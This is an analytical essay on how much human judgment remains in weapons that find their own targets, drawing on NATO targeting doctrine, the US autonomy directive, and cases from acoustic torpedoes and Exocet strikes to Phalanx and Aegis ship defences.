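# Human judgment in weapons that find their own targets, from guided munitions to autonomous agents

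## What decisions make up an attack, and who can make them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Far more systems automate only part of an attack. Homing missiles steer themselves to a target that a crew has picked. Some drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link. Decision-support systems propose targets for people to approve but do not fire.

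In an organised armed force, an attack usually results from a chain of decisions, and the people who make the early ones may never see the target. Governments have argued for more than a decade over how much of the work of an attack a machine may do. The argument is harder to follow because people on all sides talk about "the decision to attack" as though it were one act by one person.

### One radar, from guidance to impact

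NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase process that the alliance's forces are meant to follow. Suppose the target is an enemy air-defence radar on a hilltop.

In the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approves target sets, which are broad groups of connected things that serve a common task, such as an air-defence network. Nobody is considering this particular radar yet. The task force commander states what the operation should achieve and gives guidance on the no-strike list, which holds objects that law or policy protects.

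The second phase is target development. Analysts find the radar and build a file that must cover its identity, location, function, significance and description. At this stage the radar is on a list of candidate targets, and legal advisers work with the targeting staff. Intelligence staff check the file for accuracy. A Target Validation Board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then decides whether the radar fits the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and the law. If it does, it moves to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if the commander wants to limit when or how it can be attacked.

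In phase three, planners match weapons to the target and estimate the harm an attack would do around it. In phase four, the commander ranks the radar against other targets and approves the joint prioritised target list, a formal order to the subordinate commands to attack the targets on it. In phase five, a crew plans its mission and carries it out. Before firing, the crew must have positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object at this place, with this function, is a valid military objective. The crew may get this from eyesight, electronic sensors, or equipment that tells friend from foe. Phase six, assessment, comes after the impact.

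Until positive identification, as Sari points out, everyone is working from a file. The board validates the radar as the file describes it, perhaps weeks before the attack, and the enemy may have driven the radar away since then. Positive identification connects the file with a physical object. But Sari, citing Merel Ekelhof's work on targeting, notes that a crew can sometimes satisfy the procedure with a single intelligence source that provides no information about whether the object is a lawful target.

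NATO calls this process deliberate targeting, and it suits targets that staff know about well in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets identified too late for that process, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. It still includes a legal check, an estimate of civilian harm and positive identification, but there is less time, and much of the separation between the people who check and the people who approve is lost. In Sari's account, the "target" step combines the board's validation and the commander's approval into one decision, often made within a single staff cell. According to US doctrine from 2018, which Sari quotes, staff may also describe such targets in less detail before the attack. However, someone tracks the object continuously from the "fix" step onward, so the link between the file and the object is less likely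 to become outdated.

NATO uses the term "combat engagement" for cases too immediate for either procedure, in which the people on the spot make the whole choice. The doctrine's procedures do not apply to close combat, and they do not limit self-defence. The cycle therefore describes how one alliance intends to conduct its planned attacks. Much fighting happens outside it, and an army with no validation board can buy the same weapons.

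### What the official definitions settle

The US Department of Defense defines its terms in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, reprints the revised text with comments in *NOTEWORTHY*. Under the Directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Activation is the last human act required before such a weapon can attack.

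An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system. It too can fire without an operator's permission, but it is designed to let the operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. These weapons may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, so long as the operator chooses the target. The class also includes fire-and-forget missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch, even those that lock on to a target only in flight. They qualify if crews use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the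 seeker's view when it switches on. A missile's classification can therefore depend as much on how the crew fires it, and on the probability that only chosen targets are in view, as on its design.

The 2023 revision also added a definition of "specific target group", which Scharre considers the document's most significant clarification. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

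The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, uses nearly the same words to define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. A UN expert group has been drafting rules for these weapons. Its text of 5 June 2026 is close to both definitions, but it explicitly excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The American definitions given here date from 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered the military to speed up its use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the Directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

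Academic writers more often talk about a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval, "on the loop" if it can but the person supervises and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it attacks when nobody can intervene. Just Security roughly equates the first with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and the second with its operator-supervised class.

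These labels are handy but misleading. They indicate whether a person is involved, but not when that person decides or on what information. An officer who has studied the hilltop radar for a week and a soldier who has four seconds to accept or reject a box on a screen would both be in the loop. The Pentagon's classification also counts a crew as in the loop when its missile flies on for minutes after the last human decision.

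The same drone can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the orders it operates under. For example, the American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out the whole mission while someone supervises. According to Just Security, however, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop.

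### Two meanings of "select"

Every definition above depends on the verb "select", which can mean choosing a kind of thing to attack, such as enemy radars, or choosing a particular object, such as the radar on a certain hill. The ambiguity is harmless when people make both choices. But when a weapon searches for its own targets, a person chooses the kind, in the form of a target profile, and the weapon picks out an object that fits it. A target profile is the sensor pattern, such as a type of radar signal, that the weapon treats as a target.

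Whether the weapon has selected its target depends on the definition of selection. As Sari explains, the word can cover both what people contributed and the finding of the particular object, in which case the machine has done only part of it. If it means only the finding, the machine has done all of it, but that definition ignores what people contributed. Governments have taken different positions. The United Kingdom argued before the UN group in 2018 that a system such as the Phalanx can detect a target by parameters that its controller specifies, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Under the American wording, a gun that searches, evaluates threats and fires without operator input would seem to select its targets.

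The UN group has also wavered on whether to list "identify" as a separate function. It dropped the word from its May 2025 draft, on the ground that selecting a target includes identifying it, and restored it in the December 2025 draft. Some delegations worry that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully, while others worry that a narrow one would let a state escape the rules by having someone approve the machine's choices without examining them.

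The two meanings can also blur within a single attack. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose these tanks, but the swarm is now searching an area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, which is close to choosing a kind of target. The Directive does not settle whether the commander's original choice still covers each tank the swarm finds.

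Sari avoids this problem by treating selection as a series of filters, each of which removes some of the candidates, rather than as one act. He argues that this is how selection works in military practice. The first and widest filter is the Council's approval of target sets. Tests of military usefulness, intelligence quality and legality follow, then the commander's ranking, and finally positive identification. Commanders could in principle hand any one of these tasks to a machine, and software already does parts of several, but no existing system does them all.

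Sari then considers which filters a weapon might apply for itself. At one extreme, a weapon would run the full sequence, from discovering candidates to legally validating them. Sari thinks this is unrealistic for now, because even a headquarters, with far more data and computing power than any munition, automates only separate tasks. At the other extreme is a missile sent against one radar that people have already chosen. Its sensor may improve its aim, but the missile does not select the target. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before it dives), lies in between. It is plainly autonomous, but it performs only the last part of the selection. People decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble the library of their signals, set how certain a match must be, and choose the search area. The Harpy then searches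 that area for signals, compares them with the library, and attacks a match without further confirmation.

This description seems right, and it rules out the picture of a machine that decides for itself whom to fight. But it is only limited reassurance, because some filters may matter more than others. In the Harpy's case, people choose a category of target and an area, and the weapon applies the filter that selects a physical object. None of those people has looked at the particular radar it selects, or at what stands beside it. Sari himself holds that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, so nobody can fully discharge it at activation. The argument also assumes that somebody applied the earlier filters properly. A force that skips validation and loads a broad target profile leaves much more to the same machine.

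### Five questions for any weapon

It is better to ask directly about what the labels leave out. Five questions are enough for anything from a homing missile to targeting software.

1. Who fixed the kind of target?
2. Who picked the particular object?
3. How much time and area lay between the last human decision and the impact?
4. What did that person know?
5. Could anyone still stop the attack?

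The first two questions separate the meanings of "select", which can mean choosing a type of target or choosing a particular one. In the planned strike on the hilltop radar, people did both. The Council and the commander decided that air-defence radars could be attacked, and staff and crew chose this one. With the Harpy, people choose the type of target and the machine chooses the particular radar.

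The third depends on what counts as a decision. The last human decision is the latest point at which a person decided something that shaped the attack, and it need not be the launch. A crew member who presses a button on orders, with nothing to judge, may not have decided anything, in which case the last decision came earlier. Time matters because the enemy and nearby civilians move, and area matters because it affects how many things other than the intended target the weapon might encounter. The Directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator, and otherwise to break off or request further input. The 2023 text added the condition on area, which Scharre reads as ruling out weapons with no limits on time or geography. The Directive sets no figures, so a wide search over many hours could comply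 if the commander intended it.

The fourth question is the one people most often skip, perhaps because the presence of a human seems to answer it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in ground combat because machines compute and do not judge, though he allows that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. His story supports the narrower claim that a trained person who is fully in the loop, close to the event in time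 and place, and with several sources in agreement can still make the wrong decision. A person's place in the process is separate from the quality of what that person knows, and a weapon can be good on one and poor on the other.

Someone with the authority to stop an attack may still be unable to do so. An operator who supervises a weapon needs a working link to it, some sign that something is wrong, and enough time to act on that sign. Automatic safeguards can also stop an attack. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy aborts its attack if the target radar stops emitting before impact. That may save whatever is near the radar, but someone set this rule before launch, and it applies only if the radar stops emitting. It would not help a family who had parked next to a radar that was still switched on.

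## How much does a fire-and-forget weapon decide after launch?

In May 1943 American aircraft began attacking German submarines with the Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, a torpedo that used underwater microphones to locate a submarine by its sound and steer itself towards it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes the Mark 24 as the first mass-produced American weapon to automate part of an engagement. The German navy had its own acoustic torpedo, the T5 or Zaunkönig ("Wren"), which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on its microphones and turned towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Both torpedoes steered towards the loudest noise of a suitable kind and could not recognise a particular vessel.

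Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that the Wren torpedo did not take the choice of target away from the crew. A submarine captain found an enemy ship before firing, because a torpedo fired without a target would probably have been wasted. The Wren ran unguided for the first 400 metres, and then its sensor corrected the aim. This account fits an attack on a lone ship. In a convoy, however, many propellers were within range of the torpedo's microphones, and a captain who aimed at one ship might hit its neighbour. An ordinary torpedo could also hit the wrong ship, but only one that lay in its path, whereas the Wren could turn towards a ship the captain had not aimed at.

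### Lock-on before and after launch

Some later missiles avoid this problem by locking onto their target before launch. With the American Maverick, which aircraft use against vehicles and other ground targets, the pilot points the missile's sensor at a particular object, checks that it has locked on, and launches. The pilot can then turn away. The lock may still fail, but the pilot has chosen the specific object to be hit.

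Lock-on after launch is for targets beyond the range of the missile's sensor. The missile flies to where the target is expected to be, switches its sensor on, and homes in on an object that fits its settings. Many anti-ship missiles find their targets this way, and AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, can too.

In Scharre and Horowitz's example of such an attack, the other aircraft is too far away for the pilot to see, and the pilot has no picture of it. The pilot decides whether to attack using radar data, the aircraft's height and speed, its response to an electronic identification signal, and a general understanding of the situation. The pilot then tries to arrange the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in front of the missile's sensor when it switches on. In their example, nobody can recall the missile after launch.

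A weapon that flies to coordinates, such as a satellite-guided bomb, goes to a place that a person chose. If the target has left, the bomb hits whatever is there now. It cannot follow the target or find a substitute somewhere else, whereas a missile that locks on after launch can do both.

### The Exocets and the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet anti-ship missile at a group of British ships. The pilots aimed at a radar echo and could not see which ship had produced it. The group included the aircraft carrier HMS Hermes, the frigate HMS Ambuscade and the Atlantic Conveyor, a Cunard merchant ship that, according to Think Defence, was serving as an aircraft ferry.

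Ambuscade fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that creates a false radar echo. According to a caption on the ship's website, *Falklands War 1982 Photos*, the chaff "may have diverted the missile away from us and towards her". The web history *Atlantic Conveyor* gives a fuller reconstruction, in which the missiles passed behind Ambuscade, stopped tracking the false target and searched again. Two large ships were now ahead. Hermes was bow-on and emerging from her own chaff. The Atlantic Conveyor was turning hard to port, as instructed, and was almost side-on, so she would have appeared larger. The missiles hit her, twelve people died, and she later sank.

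The details are uncertain because this reconstruction infers what the sensors did from the ships' positions and the missiles' course. But David Bass, a lookout on Hermes, told the press that he saw a missile coming towards his ship. If the reconstruction is right, the Atlantic Conveyor was hit because of a British decoy, a British turn, and search rules that the missile's designers had set years earlier. The pilots made their last decision before any of this happened. They had attacked the British group, presumably hoping to hit the carrier, but no Argentine chose the Atlantic Conveyor as the target.

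The ship was carrying military aircraft, so she was still a worthwhile target for Argentina. But the missiles' sensors registered only a large echo, which a ship with no role in the war could also have produced. Article 36 (2023), a British group that campaigns on weapons, argues more generally that target profiles only approximate what people have in mind and always include other objects as well.

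### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

An Exocet reaches its target within minutes. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which entered service on surface ships in 1982, took about half an hour to fly its full range, based on the range of 460 kilometres and speed of 880 kilometres an hour given in *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*.

No ship's own sensors could find and identify a target that far away. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post that takes most of its account of the targeting systems from Norman Friedman's book *Network-Centric Warfare*, explains that the navy instead combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders into one picture of the shipping at sea. Many of these sources reported only intermittently, so the system had to estimate where a ship had gone since the last report. By the time the missile was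 in service, the information usually reached the firing ship in less than an hour.

A warship at 30 knots covers about 29 kilometres during the TASM's half-hour flight, or about 85 kilometres if the sighting was already an hour old at launch. The missile therefore had to search for its target. The crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated distance. If it had detected nothing after flying that distance, it began to weave across the area the ship could have reached, using its own radar and picking up radar signals from ships.

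The navy knew that the missile might attack the first ship it found. Planners chose a route on which the missile was likely to encounter the intended ship and unlikely to encounter merchant vessels. They also relied on a receiver that was set to recognise the intended ship's type of radar, which helped only if that radar was on.

Naval Gazing reports a simulation from the 1980s in which 139 of these missiles were fired. Seventeen hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. The other 61 apparently hit nothing. The navy's goal was for 90 per cent to hit the intended ship. Of the missiles that hit any ship, about one in five hit the right one and one in ten hit a neutral. The post gives no details of how crowded the simulated sea was or how old the sightings were, so these proportions are only a rough guide. They suggest that the main risk was hitting an enemy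 ship other than the intended one.

The navy withdrew the TASM in the early 1990s without ever using it in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, which the missile's modest speed made worse. Naval Gazing adds that the navy was quick to discard it once the Cold War ended, and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. These explanations are compatible, because a missile that often hits an enemy ship other than its intended target still threatens a large Soviet fleet, but is hard to justify when there is no such fleet and the sea is full of neutral traffic. Neither account mentions an objection to machines choosing targets. The navy has since returned to the idea of an anti-ship Tomahawk with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which can attack moving ships and belongs to a generation of the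 missile that operators can redirect in flight.

### Brimstone

Britain designed Brimstone, an anti-armour missile for aircraft, to attack columns of tanks. The crew could set a search area on the ground without seeing or locking on to any one vehicle. The missile would start searching when it reached the area, attack something that matched the radar pattern of an armoured vehicle, and destroy itself if it found no match. It could distinguish a tank from a car but not a friendly tank from an enemy one, so keeping friendly vehicles safe depended on where the crew set the area and how much they knew about what was in it.

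That suited a war against massed armour in open country much better than it suited Afghanistan, where British crews often wanted to hit one vehicle with civilians nearby. So Brimstone gained a second mode, in which a person marks the target with a laser and the missile homes in on the marked spot. The crew can watch the vehicle during the missile's flight and move the laser away if a child walks up to it. The later version gave people a decision that the earlier one had left to the missile.

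### Are they semi-autonomous?

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a lock-on-after-launch missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the sensor's view. A weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use is exempt from the review by senior officials that the Directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

Scharre and Horowitz explain the rule by arguing that a missile fired at a known target, with a narrow field of view and little time to search, has hardly any opportunity to find anything else. This reasoning is convincing for a single aircraft in an empty sky. But "maximize" sets no minimum chance of isolating the target. A crew firing into a busy strait may do everything possible to isolate it and still be likely to fail, and the weapon would apparently remain semi-autonomous.

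Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the Directive's 2012 version, objects to the whole category of semi-autonomous weapons. He points out that such a weapon may have every capability of an autonomous one except target selection, and that the operator may select the target before the weapon starts looking, so the weapon can be sent out to search for it. His main example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then about to enter production. According to a promotional video by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the missile could avoid unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, and identify the one ship it was to attack, without contact with a person. The Pentagon nevertheless classed it as semi-autonomous.

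Gubrud also explains why he thinks such a missile makes a decision. Its sensor receives a signal that varies with the weather, the angle and the enemy's countermeasures. Its computer scores how well the signal matches stored patterns, and the missile attacks if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold were set at complete certainty, the missile would never attack. Some errors are therefore inevitable, and they occur after human involvement has ended.

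Scharre and Horowitz, in an exchange that Gubrud quotes, prefer to keep the word "decision" for what people do. They add that if homing weapons count as autonomous, such weapons have existed since the Wren and the debate is a fuss about nothing. Gubrud replies that the debate is about the future. It makes little difference which side is right about the word. With the Exocets, the events that determined which ship was hit took place after launch, and the pilots had no control over them, whether or not a missile can decide anything.

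The 2023 revision answers part of Gubrud's objection, because under its new definition of a specific target group an operator cannot select a target merely by naming its type. The revision is less clear about what selection is. The 2012 text, as Gubrud quotes it, defined target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 text defines it as "the identification" of a target for engagement, and identifying one ship among several is what the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile was meant to do by itself. However, the revised Directive also includes identifying potential targets in its list of what a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so its drafters probably did not mean to reclassify anything.

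Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, repeats his 2023 complaint that people who use the common definitions of autonomous weapons do not notice how much those definitions cover. They include robots from science fiction, but also anti-radar missiles, some anti-armour weapons and the defensive guns that ships have carried for decades. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* is an example of this. He treats the American definition as the natural starting point, yet writes that no state has publicly acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz are more open about the same assumption. They start from the premise that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, and infer that any definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. A definition built on that premise cannot be evidence that existing weapons leave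 the choice of target to people.

Gubrud and Wood agree that the category of autonomous weapons is wide, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Gubrud wants governments to admit that many homing missiles are autonomous, exempt some familiar kinds by name, and ban those that search for targets. Wood argues that because these weapons are familiar, the law should regulate how people use them, as it does with other weapons, rather than impose a blanket ban.

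The Exocet attack gives Gubrud his best case. If the pilots had selected the carrier, the missiles struck a ship that nobody had selected. They would still be semi-autonomous under the American definition, because it depends on what a weapon is intended to engage, and the Directive counts being fooled by a decoy as a failure. Gubrud objects that a weapon working as intended "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". If the pilots had instead selected the whole group of ships, the missiles did not fail. The Directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular flotilla, so the Atlantic Conveyor would have been a selected target. Whether the hit was an error therefore depends on how broadly someone described the target beforehand.

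The TASM is hard to classify. CNAS classes it as autonomous, and Scharre and Horowitz list it among weapons that select their own targets, even though the crew fired it at an enemy ship they had chosen. The size of the area it might search and the number of other ships that might be there seem to put it on the other side of the line from an Exocet. This supports Gubrud's claim that the line is fuzzy, but not his stronger conclusion, borrowed from Heather Roff, that the distinction makes no difference. If the simulation is even roughly right, a wide search left it largely to chance which ship in the area the missile would hit. Gubrud's test, whether the weapon needs any further human intervention, would put the TASM in the same class as a Maverick already locked on to a tank, so he has to use his list of exemptions to separate them.

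Wood's approach works best for Brimstone. In its search mode, the missile fits the common definition of an autonomous weapon unless the crew has sent it against a particular formation they have already found. It does not fit the definition when guided by laser. A ban on the missile would make little sense because it can be used in both ways. In a separate article, Wood (2026) argues that limits set before launch can amount to real control even if nobody can intervene afterwards. For Brimstone, that is plausible when the crew has just watched a column of enemy tanks drive into an empty stretch of desert and has drawn the search area around it. It is much less plausible when the area contains a village and the crew's information is a day old, even if the missile's settings are identical.

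## Who decides to fire when a ship has seconds to defend itself?

In 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat. Until then navies had built their air defences mainly to fight aircraft, and a missile skimming the waves gave a crew much less time to find it, work out where to aim, and fire. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, trace the American Phalanx gun partly to the sinking. Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a short-range automatic weapon that destroys incoming missiles in the last seconds before impact.

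A crew loses control of a homing missile because the missile flies away. Phalanx stays bolted to the deck, and the crew can switch it off at any time, but a particular shot may come too quickly for them to stop it.

### What Phalanx does and what the crew sets

According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet, Phalanx is the only close-in weapon system in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the result by itself. (The maker of the Dutch Goalkeeper advertises much the same of its own gun.)

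*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes the sequence in automatic mode. The search radar picks up an object at about 10 miles, and the software starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. If the software confirms that the object is a threat, a second radar locks on at about 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, or at a distance the software calculates to be better, and keeps firing until it has destroyed or disabled the missile. It then turns to the next threat or ceases fire. Nobody has to do anything until the gun needs reloading, after about 21 seconds of continuous fire, based on the Navy's figures of 1,550 rounds in the magazine and 4,500 rounds a minute.

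The machine picks out its target during threat evaluation. Phalanx's software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its course could bring it into the ship, and whether its speed lies between an upper and a lower limit. This target profile is based on motion, so any object that meets these criteria fits it, whether or not it is a missile.

The crew chooses between manual and automatic mode. In manual mode the gun finds and tracks targets but fires only when a person orders it to, while in automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its criteria. The crew also sets the sectors in which the gun may fire, which matters when friendly ships are close by. They can adjust the speed and course criteria, and lowering the minimum speed allows the gun to fire at aircraft and helicopters as well as missiles. They can also order hold-fire, which stops the gun from shooting while its radar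 keeps working.

A later version, first installed in 1999, extended the gun's use to helicopters and small fast boats. RTX, the manufacturer, explains in *Last line of defense* that this version also gave operators a camera and control stations so that they can look at a target before engaging it. Early examples reportedly needed a person to point the gun at small boats. Much as with Brimstone, the designers gave the decision back to a person when the possible targets came to include things that might be harmless and that moved slowly enough to inspect.

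Officials have sometimes described the crew as having a larger role than the automatic mode seems to allow. Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence in 2014, told Parliament that Phalanx acquires its own targets but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This is plainly true in manual mode, but in automatic mode it is true only if switching the mode on counts as authorising every shot that follows. Most of the disagreement is about whether it should count.

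### The time budget

If a ship's crew first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, and it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, they have about 67 seconds before impact. With a supersonic missile at 900 metres a second, they have about 22 seconds. The table adds the stages of the Phalanx sequence, with miles converted to kilometres.

| Distance from the ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
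|---|---|---|
| 20 km, first seen | 67 s | 22 s |
| 16 km, Phalanx starts to track | 54 s | 18 s |
| 8 km, second radar locks on | 27 s | 9 s |
| 3.2 km, gun opens fire | 11 s | 3.6 s |
| 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |

Nobody has time to deliberate during the missile's last 1.5 kilometres, but people can decide earlier. Bode and Watts report that several close-in systems take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. In that time the slower missile covers 1.8 kilometres and the faster one 5.4. To begin engaging by the 1.5-kilometre mark, such a system must therefore start when the slower missile is 3.3 kilometres away or the faster one is 6.9. If the missile is first seen at 20 kilometres, people have roughly 56 seconds to think if it is the slower one, and 15 if it is the faster one, before they must hand over to the system.

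A trained crew can check a radar track against what they know about nearby traffic in 56 seconds. In 15 seconds, they can perhaps confirm something they already expected. Both figures assume that the crew detects a single missile at 20 kilometres. If they first notice the faster missile at 6 kilometres, they have less than seven seconds in all. If several missiles arrive together, the crew must divide the same time among them.

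The crew may also have longer to object than the gun takes to respond. Bode and Watts ask whether anyone could meaningfully deliberate and abort an attack in six seconds, and surely no one could. But a fast gun does not always fire six seconds after detection, because the target may still be out of range. In the Phalanx sequence, the gun opens fire about 43 seconds after it starts tracking the slower missile and about 14 seconds after it starts tracking the faster one. A supervisor watching the right screen can use that time. Six seconds is the worst case, in which the target is already in range when the radar detects it.

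### Rules written in advance on Aegis

Aegis is the computer system that connects the radar and weapons on more than eighty American warships. Those weapons include missiles with a much longer range than Phalanx. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes visiting the Navy's training centre for Aegis operators in Virginia. The centre's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained how crews decide beforehand what the system may do.

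They write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each rule ties a kind of threat to a degree of automation. There are four settings:

- In manual, people carry out the engagement themselves.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and an operator decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
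- In Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that meets the rule unless someone stops it.

A captain can combine these, for example by requiring a human act against aircraft while allowing Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the mission, the intelligence and the region, and recommends rules to the captain, who approves them. On arrival, the crew switches the rules on to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger them. The test is safe because no weapon can fire until someone turns a physical key. Only the captain, or an officer on watch whom the captain has authorized in writing, may activate the rules with the weapons enabled.

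Galluch was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no rules active, as long as he had them tested and ready. He would reserve the most automatic rules for an attack with more missiles than a watch of ten or twelve people can handle. The crew therefore decides what the system may fire at before an attack, while there is time to think, and the captain then has seconds to decide whether to let it fire.

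Scharre watched the team engage simulated targets in each setting. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. In Auto-Special, he counted a handful of heartbeats between the turn of the key and the launch. A manual shot fits within the slower missile's 67 seconds but may well not fit within the faster one's 22, and the interceptor still needs time to reach its target. The measured times also exclude the hardest part of the job, deciding whether to fire, because Galluch had only one target on the screen and had already decided to shoot it.

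Scharre was most struck by how little the sailors trusted the automation. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In the last demonstration, they let the computer fire and then destroyed the missile in flight. The head of the training school ran these demonstrations for a visitor, and a crew under attack from several directions might not turn the key back between shots. But they show that a crew can have both rules set in advance and a working way to stop the weapon.

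Phalanx crews have less say in the rules than an Aegis captain does. They adjust limits within a logic that engineers fixed long before, whereas the captain approves rules for a particular voyage. The difference matters to any claim that the machine carries out the captain's judgment. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a certification step that would expose such design choices to review before the military awards a contract. This would help because crews never make those choices themselves.

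### Twenty-eight systems on paper

Phalanx and Aegis are unusually well documented. To find out how common such arrangements are, Watts and Bode compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, eleven defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded its history, its upgrades and what its makers and users say about automation. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded the response time and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as proxies for the pressure on operators.

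Bode and Watts found that many of the close-in systems can run from detection to firing without a person, and that most can also run manually. Upgrades have tended to add automation gradually. Reported response times are 3 to 6 seconds for the Russian Kashtan-M, 4 to 6 for the Pantsir-S1, 5 to 6 for Goalkeeper, and 6 for the French Crotale and the British Rapier. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes 9 or 10 seconds. Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and argue that this has lowered the standard of human control that states accept.

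The catalogue is better evidence of what the machines can do than of how people use them. Its response times come from manufacturers, a think tank, an advocacy group and enthusiasts' websites, and it has none for Phalanx or Aegis. It gives Rapier a six-second response time, yet the same entry describes an operator who finds the target through a telescope and steadies it with a joystick before firing. This suggests that, at least on paper, a system can respond quickly with a person in the loop.

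The catalogue is not a random sample either. The two researchers deliberately included systems that others had called unproblematic, such as Phalanx, and systems that had shot down airliners. They also acknowledge that much of the technical detail is secret, that manufacturers use "autonomous" to mean different things, and that the rules of engagement, which determine when a crew may use automatic mode, are mostly unknown. They therefore ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament in 2023, goes further and says that the operator's role in authorising a strike generally cannot be verified from open sources. That is a serious gap for an argument about how much control operators have. The catalogue shows that automatic modes are widespread, but how often crews use them, and for how long at a time, is unknown.

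### Phalanx in use

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Stark carried a Phalanx, an automatic defensive gun, but it did not fire. By most accounts the crew had left it on standby and learned of the missiles from a lookout only moments before impact. If so, the last human decision that shaped the outcome was to leave the gun on standby, whether by choice or out of habit. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and a captain who sets an automatic gun to fire when neutral aircraft are nearby risks shooting one down. A year later, in the same waters, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and destroyed it.

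Automatic mode also failed in the 1991 Gulf War. The frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic when Iraqi missiles threatened the battleship USS Missouri. The catalogue records a malfunction. The usual account is that the gun fired at chaff that Missouri had released as a decoy, and that a few rounds struck the battleship. Chaff is meant to look like a target, so it is debatable whether the gun malfunctioned. It seems to have applied its criteria to an object its users had not considered when they switched it on.

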